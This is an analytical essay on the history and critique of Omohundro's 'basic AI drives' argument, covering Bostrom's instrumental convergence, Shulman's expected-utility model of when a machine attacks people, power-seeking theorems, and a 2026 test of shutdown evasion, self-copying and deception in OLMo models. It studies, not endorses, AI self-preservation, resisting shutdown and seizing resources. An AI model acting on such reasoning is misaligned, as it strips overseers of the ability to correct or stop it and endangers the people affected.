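Omohundro adapted some of his material to the occasion, and the traveller in his example of circular preferences now drove between Memphis, New York and Chicago. He cited the $8 billion human self-improvement industry to show how strong the urge to improve oneself can be. This is weak evidence about machines, because people buy self-help books for reasons specific to humans. He ended by saying that designers should include human values, so that their systems would have wisdom as well as intelligence.

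The transcript may not match exactly what the audience heard. Someone revised it for clarity, and Omohundro approved the result before publishing it in February 2009, almost a year after the talk.

### Arkin's robots and the chess robot

Omohundro used Arkin's talk as his starting point. Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, had finished by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro replied that "even chess robots have the potential to be harmful".

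Omohundro spoke after Arkin, but not directly after him. Arkin spoke in the main conference, in a session on the architecture of AGI systems, and is not on the list of workshop speakers. The codes on the photographs in Flickr's collection suggest that Arkin's session was on 2 March, the day before Omohundro's talk.

Arkin's paper was part of a much longer technical report. Its abstract, reprinted in lemonodor's *Ethics in Lethal Robots* (2008), describes a control system to keep an autonomous robot's lethal actions within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Arkin planned to add this system to existing kinds of robot. In his conclusions, which appear in Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), he called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". He was more hopeful about the eventual result. According to The Kurzweil Library's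 *A Soldier, Taking Orders From Its Ethical Judgment Center* (2008), he told the New York Times that November of his hypothesis that intelligent robots could behave more ethically on the battlefield than humans currently can.

The two men had different worries. A military robot is dangerous because people arm it and send it to fight, so its designers must specify which attacks are lawful and block the rest. Omohundro's chess robot has no weapons and no orders to hurt anyone, but he expected it to steal resources and break into other machines to copy itself. A system that checked only the use of weapons would miss both.

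Omohundro argued that an intelligent system would get around a ban on self-modification. The same argument could apply to Arkin's constraints, though Omohundro did not say so in the talk. It would be a serious problem for Arkin only if the robot could understand its own controls and expected to do its job better without them. Arkin's approach of adding constraints from outside could work well enough for a robot that simply follows its program.

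### De Garis's show of hands

The best-known story about AGI-08 concerns another speaker, Hugo de Garis. He was directing a four-year project in China to build an artificial brain from 15,000 evolved neural network modules, and he expected machines like this to start a war. His workshop paper, *The Artilect War*, predicts that humanity will divide into "Cosmists", who want to build "artilects" (godlike machines far more intelligent than people), and "Terrans", who want to stop them. It also predicts that the two sides will fight a war late in this century that kills billions.

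De Garis's paper appeared in the same part of the book as Omohundro's, but he feared the machines themselves for different reasons. He wrote that artilects might come to see people as pests and decide to wipe them out, whereas Omohundro's example of a dangerous machine was a chess robot with no opinion of people. De Garis also thought that engineers would probably have to evolve artilects rather than design them, which would make their behaviour too complex to predict. Omohundro disagreed, expecting even evolved systems to become more predictable as they improved themselves.

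On 19 March, a little over two weeks after the conference, Omohundro told a meeting of the World Transhumanist Association about a question de Garis had put to the audience in Memphis. De Garis had asked how many of them felt they should still proceed "full speed ahead" if AGI had a high likelihood of causing human extinction. Omohundro said he expected to see no hands and was shocked when half the audience raised theirs. He concluded that AI researchers needed a much greater awareness of morality.

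Only one witness to this vote is known. It is very plausible that a vote like this took place, because de Garis wrote in his paper that he usually held one at the end of his talks on artilects. But he wrote the paper before the conference, so it cannot confirm what happened there.

The paper also gives the milder question that de Garis normally asked, which was whether humanity should build artilects "despite the risk that they might decide" to wipe it out. A researcher who would accept a 1 per cent risk of extinction but not a 60 per cent risk would vote yes to this question and no to the one Omohundro reported. If de Garis used his normal wording in Memphis, Omohundro's version makes the audience sound much more reckless than it was. But de Garis may equally have changed the question for specialists. The workshop's web page links to a video and a transcript of his talk, which would be better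 evidence of the wording than anyone's memory.

The result was not unusual for de Garis, who reported that his audiences normally split between 60/40 and 40/60 and that most people, like him, were highly ambivalent. A show of hands hides this ambivalence because people who are torn still have to pick a side. If the question in Memphis was the usual one, AGI researchers answered it much as his other audiences did, and the vote is poor evidence that they were especially careless. If Omohundro remembered the question correctly, the result is far more disturbing, though it still rests on one man's estimate of how many hands were up.

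### How the audience took the talk

Neither Goertzel nor any other attendee seems to have published an account at the time of how people reacted to Omohundro's ten-minute talk. The attendee whose photographs are on Flickr wrote captions with careful notes on several of the technical talks, including the slides on learning and knowledge representation. The captions mention Omohundro as the chair of the session on reasoning.

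When the organisers planned the next conference, for Arlington, Virginia, in March 2009, they called the Memphis workshop "very successful" and extended its successor to a full day with invited speakers, according to AGI-09's *The Future of AI*. Their praise is weak evidence of its success because they had an event to advertise, but the longer programme suggests real demand for the subject. That demand is not evidence that the people building AGI accepted what Omohundro had told them about their own systems.

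## How the argument was credited, criticised and tested after 2008

Carl Shulman, whose comments Omohundro had acknowledged in Memphis, soon built on the argument. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), he started from the drives and asked when they would lead a machine to fight people. The EA Forum's reference entry *Basic AI drive* lists the report as a publication of the Singularity Institute, under its later name. In *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, an abstract for the 2011 AGI conference, Shulman cited Omohundro's 2008 paper for the observation that a wide variety of utility functions favour similar actions, although Yudkowsky had published much the same observation at the institute in 2001.

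### Bostrom's restatement

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called Omohundro's two papers "pioneering" and said his own underlying idea was the same. He objected to the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug that willpower can sometimes resist. He gave the example of filing a tax return, which helps people pursue many of their goals by keeping them out of trouble, though nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He wrote of "convergent instrumental values" instead.

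Bostrom also added the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. It contradicts the expectation that a very intelligent machine would see for itself that counting grains of sand is pointless. Even if a machine could have almost any goal, instrumental convergence makes some prediction possible, since a machine that counts sand and one that makes paperclips both have a use for energy. Bostrom warned that this predicts only what the machine will try to gain, not the particular steps it will take.

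His list has five entries. Self-preservation and resource acquisition also appear in Omohundro's work, and "goal-content integrity" is the protection of the utility function. Cognitive enhancement and technological perfection cover most of what Omohundro called self-improvement and efficiency, but the list omits creativity.

Bostrom's less visible but more important change was to skip Omohundro's step from self-improvement to maximising expected utility and begin with agents that were already good at working out how to reach their goals. He also denied that they would have a strong general reason to remove every inconsistency from their beliefs. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by being inconsistent and may save effort. Bostrom's version therefore avoids most of the objections that Bales and others raised to the step from avoiding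 waste to maximising utility, but it doesn't cover machines that start out without clear goals, which Omohundro had wanted to include.

Bostrom gave exceptions for most of the instrumental goals he listed. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to be clever, and a sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others check that it had done so, to get deals that nobody would otherwise offer it. A software agent that can copy itself may place little value on the survival of one particular copy, so Bostrom thought that preserving goals was in a sense more fundamental than self-preservation.

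He allowed fewer exceptions to the drive to acquire resources. A machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, go on using resources to check that there really are 32. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if using resources has no drawback for the machine and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. The exceptions he did allow concern a machine's circumstances. One without an efficient way to gather resources may gain too little from expansion to justify the effort, and one that arrives late may find that its rivals have already taken everything.

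James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, introduced general readers to the drives in *Our Final Invention* (2013), a book on the dangers of AI for which he interviewed Omohundro. His chapter "Four Basic Drives" uses the list from the Singularity Summit, which includes creativity.

### Cooperation as a convergent subgoal

Mark Waser drew a more optimistic conclusion in 2008, arguing that cooperation and trade are convergent subgoals too, and that intelligent systems must therefore become ethical. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) quotes his description of ethics as "an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior". J. Storrs Hall had made a similar argument in 2007 from comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade.

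In an invented example of the principle, a machine can design 10 chips or dig 10 tonnes of ore in an hour, while a person can design a tenth of a chip or dig 1 tonne. For each tonne dug, the machine gives up one chip, but the person gives up only a tenth of a chip. If the machine buys ore from the person at half a chip per tonne, both are better off.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied that a machine will trade only while it gains more from trade than from force. If it could seize the ore and the land around it, comparative advantage would give it no reason to trade. They granted that Waser's intuition is reasonable for a machine not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. In 2001, Yudkowsky had put the same limit on alliances.

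Most machines near that limit could not be sure of winning a fight, and this was the case that interested Shulman. A language model wrote the abstract that accompanies his report in one online bibliography, but the comparison in it is simple. The machine weighs the expected utility of cooperating against that of an attack that may fail. If p is its chance of winning, it attacks only when

p × U(win) + (1 − p) × U(lose) > U(cooperate)

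A lower chance of success therefore also makes the machine less willing to try. Suppose, as an invented example, that victory would bring the machine 10,000 units of resources, cooperation 100 and defeat none. If its utility is simply the amount of resources, it attacks when its chance of winning is above 1 per cent. If its utility is the square root of that amount, the three outcomes are worth 100, 10 and 0, and it attacks only when its chance is above 10 per cent. A machine that 100 units would satisfy completely has no reason to attack.

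Shulman suggested building systems whose demands for resources people could easily meet. He also suggested that people commit themselves credibly to narrowing the gap between what a machine gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. Such a commitment would matter because, under the inequality, a machine that expects people to scrap it whatever it does gains nothing by cooperating, so even a tiny chance of victory justifies an attack. The reassurance is temporary, because p rises as machines become more capable. Bostrom made this point about a machine that calculates digits of pi. It might cooperate as long as that produced the most digits, and turn on people as soon as it expected to produce more by destroying them.

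### The paper as a prediction

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined Omohundro's paper alongside four other famous statements about AI, including the proposal for the Dartmouth conference that launched the field and Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009. The essay *AI prediction case study 5*, which gives the example of the Puritan who distrusted learning, comes from its chapter on Omohundro.

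They divided Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an AI of ordinary design could develop the drives, and a strong claim, that it very probably would. They considered the weak claim nearly certain because each step he describes makes the machine better at achieving its goal, so nothing in its original programming would prevent that step.

Armstrong and his co-authors thought the strong claim needs assumptions that Omohundro had not defended. One is that becoming a perfectly consistent maximiser is worth the risk. A maximiser sacrifices whatever its utility function leaves out, so a machine that doesn't fully understand its own values could permanently lose some of them by writing the function down. A chess machine with a faint preference for elegant games might count only wins and never play an elegant game again. The losses from staying inconsistent, on the other hand, may be small.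 People buy extended warranties they don't need, but few keep falling for the same trick until they have nothing left. Armstrong and his co-authors expected the pressure to become consistent to be strongest among fierce competitors and weaker in a group whose members agree not to exploit one another.

The strong claim also assumes that a machine would sacrifice anything else to the drives. This is plausible if machines have much simpler goals than people do, which Armstrong and colleagues thought was a fairly reasonable assumption, though still an assumption. They concluded that the paper worked better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. They also thought it could be useful even if it was wrong about real machines, as supply and demand curves are useful to economists. For example, a designer could explain exactly how a proposed system differs from Omohundro's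 ideal agent and whether the difference makes it safer.

Omohundro defines a drive as a tendency that is present unless someone counteracts it, which commits him to the strong claim. The weak claim still gives designers a reason to check for the drives, but no estimate of how often they will find them.

### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to replace the informal argument with proofs. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so this was not an outside check. They modelled a universe divided into regions, with an agent that acts in every region at each step. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent scores each region's final state and chooses the plan with the highest total score.

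They asked what happens to a region whose state makes no difference to the agent's score, such as the one where people live. The agent may be able to extract resources there without any lasting loss of other resources, an opportunity they called a "cheap lunch". If those resources would let the agent get a better result elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region.

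Another theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. Suppose the agent can score at most 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 130 with them, and that its score for the region itself can vary by at most 20. Taking the resources lets it gain 30 elsewhere and lose at most 20 in the region, so it still takes them. If the region's score could vary by 40, the theorem would not show whether the agent takes the resources.

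Their toy example is a universe of bits in which the agent wants as many ones as possible. The agent can "burn" a bit, which leaves it permanently disordered, and use the energy to turn a zero elsewhere into a one. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and other regions have enough zeros to convert, it burns all or all but one of that region's bits. If it cares about the region, it sets some bits to one and burns nearly all the rest. Either way, residents who wanted some other pattern of bits would not get it.

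Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that resources are too abundant for machines to bother with ours. They replied that abundance elsewhere is not enough, and that Tipler would have to show that exploiting the Earth uses more resources than it yields, even though each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day.

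In "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals", Benson-Tilsen and Soares called the mathematics easy and accepted that the theorems would seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. Their agent can foresee the result of every plan, which no real machine can do. It also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model represents being switched off or becoming more intelligent only crudely. The model leaves out any way in which extra resources could harm the agent. The proofs therefore support the claim that a maximiser would seek resources, but they add little to the case that it would protect itself or that AI systems would be maximisers in the first place.

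### Counting goals

Alexander Turner and his colleagues studied the thesis's claim about a wide range of goals. His colleagues included Rohin Shah, who had objected to deriving goals from consistency alone. They first posted *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* in 2019, two years before the version that later authors usually cite. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less.

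In a small example of this reasoning, a machine must choose between staying off for ever and staying for ever in one of three rooms. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four states in 24 different orders. Being off has the highest reward in 6 of them and one of the rooms does in the other 18, so staying on is best for three-quarters of these goals. With 99 rooms, the share would be 99 per cent.

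The power of a state, in this theory, is how well an agent starting there could do on average, over the goals it might have. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the definition as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V* is the value of the best course of action from state s, R(s) is the reward in s, and γ is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps with each step into the future. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the rewards the agent can still influence, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

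Turner and his colleagues proved that if the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power as the second for most ways of shuffling the rewards. They also proved that, when neither set of futures can be reached by other moves, heading for the larger set tends to be the best choice. Since an agent that is switched off usually can't reach any other state, most ways of shuffling the rewards favour avoiding shutdown.

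This does not make seeking power the best choice by definition. In one of their examples, a move to a state with a power of 2/3 is more likely to be optimal than a move to a state with a power of 3/4. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the results beyond perfect optimisers to any method of choosing that can be redirected towards other outcomes by changing a setting, such as its goal. According to Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the prediction applies to trained systems only so far as they optimise the reward function they were trained on.

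Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about a real machine by counting shuffled goals, because a real machine acts on the goal it has. The count also depends on how the world is divided into states. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the machine can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. By the same theorem, most goals would now favour Dreamland. If that prediction is right, the danger is easy to remove. If it is wrong because any sensible machine would treat all those states as much alike, then the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour. The small case above has the same weakness, since most shuffled goals would favour being off if "off" counted as 100 different states, one for each position of the cooling fan.

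Thorstad also objects to the word "implying" in Bostrom's definition, because an agent won't necessarily do something just because it would help. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. This is a good objection to predictions about machines with many values, but it has less force against Omohundro's chess robot, which values only chess. Thorstad's main target is the claim that machines would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which is much stronger than Omohundro's claim. A robot could steal computing time and resist its off switch without seeking that much power.

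In "Instrumental divergence" (2025), J. Dmitri Gallow countered that agents with different goals also need different means, so one should expect divergence as well as convergence. By Thorstad's account, Gallow found that rational agents may tend to keep their options open, which agrees with Turner's result. But he denied that this leads to an attack on people, since getting rid of them could close off options by leaving a machine with fewer agents to interact with. He also distinguished keeping an option open from making it as secure as possible.

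### A test on a trained language model

Researchers have reported language models that deceive people or resist shutdown in experiments, but few have measured how such behaviour changes during training. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues built InstrumentalEval, a test for such behaviour with 76 tasks in six categories, including evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and pretending to share people's aims. Another language model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour.

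Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave these tasks to 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model. Its developers first trained it to imitate example answers, then to prefer better answers to worse ones. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model earns a reward when a program confirms its answer, for example to a mathematical problem. If optimising for a reward produces convergent subgoals, they should become more common during this last stage.

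OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as the judge, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same answers as a check.

| Stage of training | GPT-4o flagged | GPT-4o did not flag | The two judges agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 25.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Preferences | 38.2% | 61.8% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement, step 200 | 46.1% | 53.9% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement, step 800 | 22.4% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |

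Alparslan and colleagues concluded that instrumental behaviour rises early in reinforcement learning and then falls below its starting level. But most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, when the model was learning preferences. The peak at step 200 may be partly chance, since the rate was 34.2 per cent at step 175 and 38.2 per cent at step 275. The fall is larger and steadier. Between the imitation stage and the final model, 13 tasks stopped being flagged and 3 were newly flagged. In a larger model of the same family, with 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent, though the team tested only its first and last versions.

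The second judge provides much less support than it seems to, because Gemini seems to have found almost no instrumental behaviour at any stage, which leaves the whole rise and fall dependent on GPT-4o's judgement. The last two columns of the table are almost identical, as they would be if Gemini had flagged nothing and the judges had agreed on exactly the answers that GPT-4o did not flag. At both the imitation stage and the end, the average gap between the judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's own average score, as it would if Gemini had given every answer a zero. Alparslan and his co-authors describe the agreement as moderate and recommend checking a sample with human judges.

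Many of the tasks are also worded in a way that encourages the behaviour they measure. In one, the model is helping to organise a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and is asked for any steps "that humans may not immediately notice". About half of the tasks use openly harmful wording like this. Alparslan and his colleagues found that differences in framing explained about 15 per cent of the variation in scores, too little to account for the fall.

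They suggest that rewards for correct mathematics or code give a model little reason to acquire resources or protect itself. Omohundro's argument leads to the same expectation, because a mathematical problem ends when the model answers it. Like a chess robot with only a few days left to play, the model gains little by protecting itself. The fall therefore doesn't count against his argument, though it is slight evidence against the looser idea that any kind of reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to seek power. Even that is uncertain because, as the three researchers acknowledge, the final model might have the same inclinations as before and express them less often.

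The test also measured only what the model wrote, in situations where it could not copy itself or disable a switch, but Omohundro's claim was about what machines would do.

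## Did Omohundro reach the argument independently of the Singularity Institute?

Omohundro's earliest dated statement of the drives is his talk at the Singularity Institute's Summit on 9 September 2007, so he had some contact with the institute before the argument became public. It is less clear how much contact he had, or for how long. No draft, letter or talk from before that summer is publicly known to contain the drives, so any answer depends on a few dated events, what people said afterwards and a comparison of the texts.

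### Contacts before and after the Summit

The earliest dated link between Omohundro and the institute is an August 2007 announcement on SL4, Yudkowsky's mailing list. *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* lists Omohundro among the speakers as the founder of Self-Aware Systems, and Yudkowsky as a "Friendly AI pioneer" and cofounder of the institute. The organisers must have known something about Omohundro's work before they invited him, but they might have learned of it only that year.

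At the Summit, Omohundro introduced I. J. Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion by saying that "Eliezer" had mentioned it. He then quoted three sentences of it, so he may well have had the passage ready before he heard Yudkowsky speak. He also referred to another speaker as "Jamais", so his use of Yudkowsky's first name doesn't show that the two were friends.

Omohundro was on the institute's Advisory Board by 1 October. In *The Singularity Summit 2007*, a post about the event, Omohundro (2007) mentioned the seat and praised the institute's work on the social consequences of AI, but he did not say when he had joined. The August announcement doesn't mention the seat, but that is only weak evidence that he hadn't yet joined. It also describes Peter Thiel only by his companies, though Thiel had been on the board of advisors for eighteen months. Omohundro could have joined before the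 Summit or in the three weeks after it.

The institute interviewed him later that October. The 25-minute conversation covered self-improving AI, its effects on society and how humanity will choose its future, according to his company's website (Self-Aware Systems, 2009). All four drives were already public by then, so the interview cannot have been their source. An early version of the argument is more likely to appear in two podcasts he recorded before the Summit, one with Dan Farber of ZDNet and one with Cameron Reilly of the Podcast Network.

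No public record seems to show when Omohundro joined the board, first met Yudkowsky or first read anything by him. It is also unknown whether he attended the first Summit, held at Stanford in May 2006. He could easily have done so, since his AGI-08 paper gives his company's address as Palo Alto, which is next to Stanford.

Yudkowsky's writing was easy to find. By June 2006, people on several mailing lists were discussing a draft of his chapter on AI and global risk. In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to SL4, Hibbard (2006) argued with him about supervised learning and reinforcement, and copied in three other lists, including one about AGI and one belonging to the World Transhumanist Association. Someone trying to build a self-improving machine might well have followed such discussions, but there is no evidence that Omohundro did.

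### What Carl Shulman contributed

Carl Shulman's influence is easier to trace because Omohundro acknowledged it in Memphis. He credited Shulman with comments that led to additions to the paper and with the exception about deterrence. The transcript spells the surname "Schulman", so a search for the correct spelling finds neither mention.

Shulman's exception to the rule that systems protect their goals improved an existing argument, since Omohundro had stated the rule at the Summit six months earlier. A paper's acknowledgements are similarly limited evidence. They show that someone discussed the ideas with the author, perhaps to disagree, and people usually comment on a draft after the author has had the main idea.

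A missing citation doesn't prove independence either, since people forget where they first met a general idea. In these two talks, Omohundro credited von Neumann, Aumann and others for the economics, but mentioned Yudkowsky only once, for having quoted Good. He credited Shulman in a ten-minute talk, so he would probably have credited Yudkowsky with the list of drives if he had knowingly taken it from him. This is modest evidence against deliberate borrowing, and weaker evidence against borrowing he didn't notice, because a specific suggestion from a colleague is easier to remember than the source of a broad idea.

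Peter (2008) reports in *Steve Omohundro on AI Risks*, a blog post of 25 March, that Shulman also found a fault in one of Omohundro's ideas for making AI safe. Peter was describing a recent talk, probably the one Omohundro had given to the World Transhumanist Association six days earlier. Omohundro had proposed a utility function that included the goal of shutting the AI off after a set time. This seems sensible because a machine with little time left usually gains little by acquiring resources or rewriting itself. In Peter's brief account, Shulman's objection concerned how the AI would calculate expected utilities for the unlikely case that physics is different from what it appears to be.

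Invented numbers can illustrate one way this might go wrong. A chess machine has a year to run and expects to win 1,000 games. It also believes there is a one in a million chance that unknown physics would let it win ten billion games in that year, if it spent the year looking for a way. The expected value of looking is

0.000001 × 10,000,000,000 = 10,000 wins

This has ten times the value of ordinary chess, so the machine stops playing and starts gathering equipment despite the time limit.

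Omohundro said in the talk that he had largely stopped working to create intelligent software because he was concerned about how to specify an AI's goals safely. Peter reported that Shulman's objection had contributed to this decision. Shulman later worked for the institute, so someone close to its thinking had influenced Omohundro's plans by early 2008. But Omohundro's proposal to shut a machine off after a set time suggests that he was already worried about what it might do if it kept running. Shulman helped convince him that the problem was harder than he had thought, but probably didn't introduce him to it.

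### What people said about the origin

Omohundro's claim to have "discovered the Basic AI Drives" comes from Self-Aware Systems' *Author*, an undated biography on his website. The biography dates from his time as a research scientist at Facebook and describes Self-Aware Systems in the past tense, so it is a retrospective account. It mentions the drives near the end of a long list of achievements, without giving the date or circumstances of the discovery. In the same sentence he "invented" self-improving AI but "discovered" the drives, which may imply that they were already there for anyone to find. Even read literally, the claim is compatible with Yudkowsky having published a similar list first, because two people can discover the same thing separately.

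A 2024 podcast page places the idea much earlier, in Omohundro's years at the University of Illinois in the late 1980s. If so, he could not have taken it from the institute, which was founded more than a decade later. This is not impossible, since Good's article and the economic theory were both available and Omohundro knew enough mathematics to combine them. But although he published steadily over the next two decades, the first dated mention of the drives is from 2007.

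His career after Illinois also casts doubt on the earlier date. In September 2007 he was still running a company trying to build a self-improving machine, and according to Peter he had largely stopped by the following March. This doesn't refute the earlier date, because he could have believed in the drives and still thought that a well-chosen utility function would make the machine safe. But it fits more easily with an argument whose consequences he was still working out in 2007. A short summary of a long career can also easily confuse when someone became interested in intelligent machines with when he reached a particular conclusion about them.

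James Barrat's interviews have a similar weakness as evidence of the date. His book came out in 2013, when the drives were already well known under Omohundro's name, and knowing this could have influenced how anyone, including Omohundro, recalled the idea's origin.

People at the institute also used Omohundro's name for the argument. Shulman put his name in the title of a 2010 report, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares began their paper by attributing the argument to him, though the institute had published Yudkowsky's list in 2001. Shulman's usage has some weight because he had discussed the paper with Omohundro while Omohundro was still revising it. But researchers often name an idea after the paper usually cited for it, and Omohundro had written a short paper about the drives, whereas Yudkowsky's version was one section of a very long document. The credit shows whose formulation people found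 useful, but not how Omohundro arrived at it.

Peter's post is more informative about how Omohundro's ideas relate to Yudkowsky's, because he knew the work of both and wrote within weeks of the Memphis talk. He thought Omohundro's most important concerns resembled Yudkowsky's, and that Omohundro presented them in a more organised way that was more likely to convince mainstream researchers. He did not say that either man had taken them from the other.

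Peter also noticed disagreements between Omohundro and Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known thinker. Yudkowsky made strong claims about how quickly AI would improve, while Omohundro worded his arguments so that they hardly depended on the speed. Yudkowsky also seemed certain that the first self-improving AI would become powerful enough to take over the world. Omohundro leaned towards solutions in which several AIs prevent any one of them from imposing its goals, though Peter thought he had no good reason to rely on this. These disagreements make it unlikely that Omohundro was simply repeating the institute's views, even though he sat on its Advisory Board. He could still have borrowed the argument while rejecting the conclusions its author drew from it.

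### The texts compared

The table compares Yudkowsky's list in *Creating Friendly AI* with Omohundro's Summit talk, 2008 paper and Memphis talk. The Summit talk is a better guide to Omohundro's thinking in 2007 than the paper he posted that October, because he revised the paper on 21 January 2008, after at least sixteen weeks on the Advisory Board.

| | Yudkowsky before 2007 | Omohundro 2007 | Omohundro 2008 |
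|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Yes, because the machine is usually the handiest agent with its goals | Yes, because its own death has the lowest possible utility | Yes, because a robot that is off plays no more chess |
| Goal preservation | Yes, but designers should avoid it | Yes, as part of self-preservation | Yes, as a main drive with three exceptions |
| Resources | Yes, mainly matter for computing | Yes: space, time, matter and free energy | Yes, the same four |
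| Efficiency | Only within the general aim of being more effective | Yes, as the first drive, with a rule for dividing resources | Yes, beside resource acquisition |
| Self-improvement | Yes | Yes, but as the starting point and not one of the four drives | Yes, as the first drive |
| Creativity | Partly, through curiosity and a sense of beauty | Yes, as the fourth drive | Not in the paper's abstract or the talk |
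| Derivation from economic theory | No, though the machine weighs outcomes by probability | Yes, through vulnerabilities | Yes, in a shorter form |

Self-preservation, goal preservation, resources and self-improvement appear in all three columns. Anyone who thinks Omohundro restated the institute's ideas can cite these four rows, which are the most important parts of his argument.

The reasons behind the entries match less well. Yudkowsky recognised that a machine would accept an equally good replacement, whereas Omohundro overstated the case at the Summit by assigning the lowest possible utility to almost any future without the machine. If he had been working from Yudkowsky's document, he would have had a reason to avoid this mistake. He might have left out the point about replacements to save time, but it takes only a sentence to make.

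Omohundro also had material with no equivalent in Yudkowsky's list, such as his rule for dividing resources and his scheme for energy encryption. On the day of the talk, a blogger wrote a post about the scheme called *Energy encryption*. He could find no earlier use of the phrase in that sense and thought the scheme was probably impossible.

More importantly, the blog post shows that the economic part of Omohundro's argument was there on 9 September. It summarizes the talk as a case that a self-improving machine would be a rational economic actor and would try to remove the biases that get in the way of its utility function. Without the post, someone might suspect that Omohundro had added the economics by the time the transcript appeared, which was only after the board seat became public.

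The institute's influence is easiest to suspect in the changes Omohundro made to the argument between September 2007 and March 2008. Goal preservation grew from a few sentences about keeping copies of the utility function into one of the main drives. Wireheading is absent from the Summit transcript but appears in the Memphis talk, with a register that counts chess wins, much like the counter in Yudkowsky's example. Omohundro introduced it as a danger that "many people are worried about" and did not claim the question as his own. By then he had been in contact with people who discussed it.

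The changes may have had other causes. Omohundro was speaking at a workshop on the ethics of AGI, where how a machine's goals can go wrong was an obvious topic. The comparison with rats that press a lever for pleasure was already famous, and a programmer could easily see that a program could change a count of its successes stored in memory. Dropping creativity also made Omohundro's list less like Yudkowsky's, which had included curiosity and a sense of beauty.

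### How two people could write the same list

Both men could have derived the four shared entries from Good's idea of a machine that designs better machines and economists' model of an agent that chooses by expected utility. Anyone who combines these ideas and asks what would help such a machine achieve more will quickly arrive at those four entries.

In 2007, Hall imagined an ideally rational machine without giving it any subgoals, so the shared sources don't lead to the drives by themselves. A writer also has to ask what subgoals such a machine would have.

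A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the overlap proves. Suppose a writer who was restating Yudkowsky's list had a 90 per cent chance of including the four shared entries, and a writer who was working from expected utility alone had a 60 per cent chance. Finding all four then multiplies the odds in favour of restatement by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. Next, consider the point that a machine would accept an equally good replacement. Suppose the restater had a 40 per cent chance of repeating it in his talk and the separate thinker had a 10 per cent chance of coming up with it. Omohundro did not include it, so the odds change by a factor of

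(1 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 0.6 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.67

The two factors multiply to 1, so the odds end up unchanged. Other numbers would change the result somewhat, but the comparison would strongly favour restatement only if the texts shared something that a separate thinker was unlikely to produce. Yudkowsky's section contains several such details, including the word "supergoal" and the agent from Aldebaran, but none of them appears in Omohundro's two talks.

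### Three explanations

Three things fit the view that Omohundro worked out the drives before he had anything to do with the institute. He organised the list in his own way, he had a derivation that Yudkowsky did not, and he had a practical reason to ask the question, since anyone trying to build a self-improving machine would sooner or later ask what it would do to itself after many rewrites. There is no trace of the argument from before the summer of 2007, but this counts only slightly against the view. Omohundro was running a small company and had no particular reason to publish his thoughts about its risks until someone invited him to speak.

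Another possibility is that the institute gave Omohundro the question and he answered it with his own methods. In that case, we would expect his reasons for worrying, but not his proof, to resemble the institute's. His Summit talk fits this well, since he opened with Good's warning and took the rest from economic theory. So does the growth of his concern about safety while he was in contact with the institute's circle. In September he spoke of "a remarkable window of opportunity" to build human values into machines, and six months later he had largely stopped trying to build the machines. But his own project already raised the question, so he didn't need anyone to give it to him. The institute may have made the question seem more urgent, or only given him an interested audience.

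The explanation least favourable to Omohundro is that he restated ideas he had read in the institute's writing or heard from its members. This would account for the four shared entries and the order of publication, and he had been in the same part of California as the institute for at least two and a half years, so he had time to encounter the ideas. It does not easily explain the missing vocabulary, the cruder account of survival or the disagreements that Peter noticed. Most importantly, it cannot explain Omohundro's derivation from a theory of rational choice, because Yudkowsky had not based his list on one.

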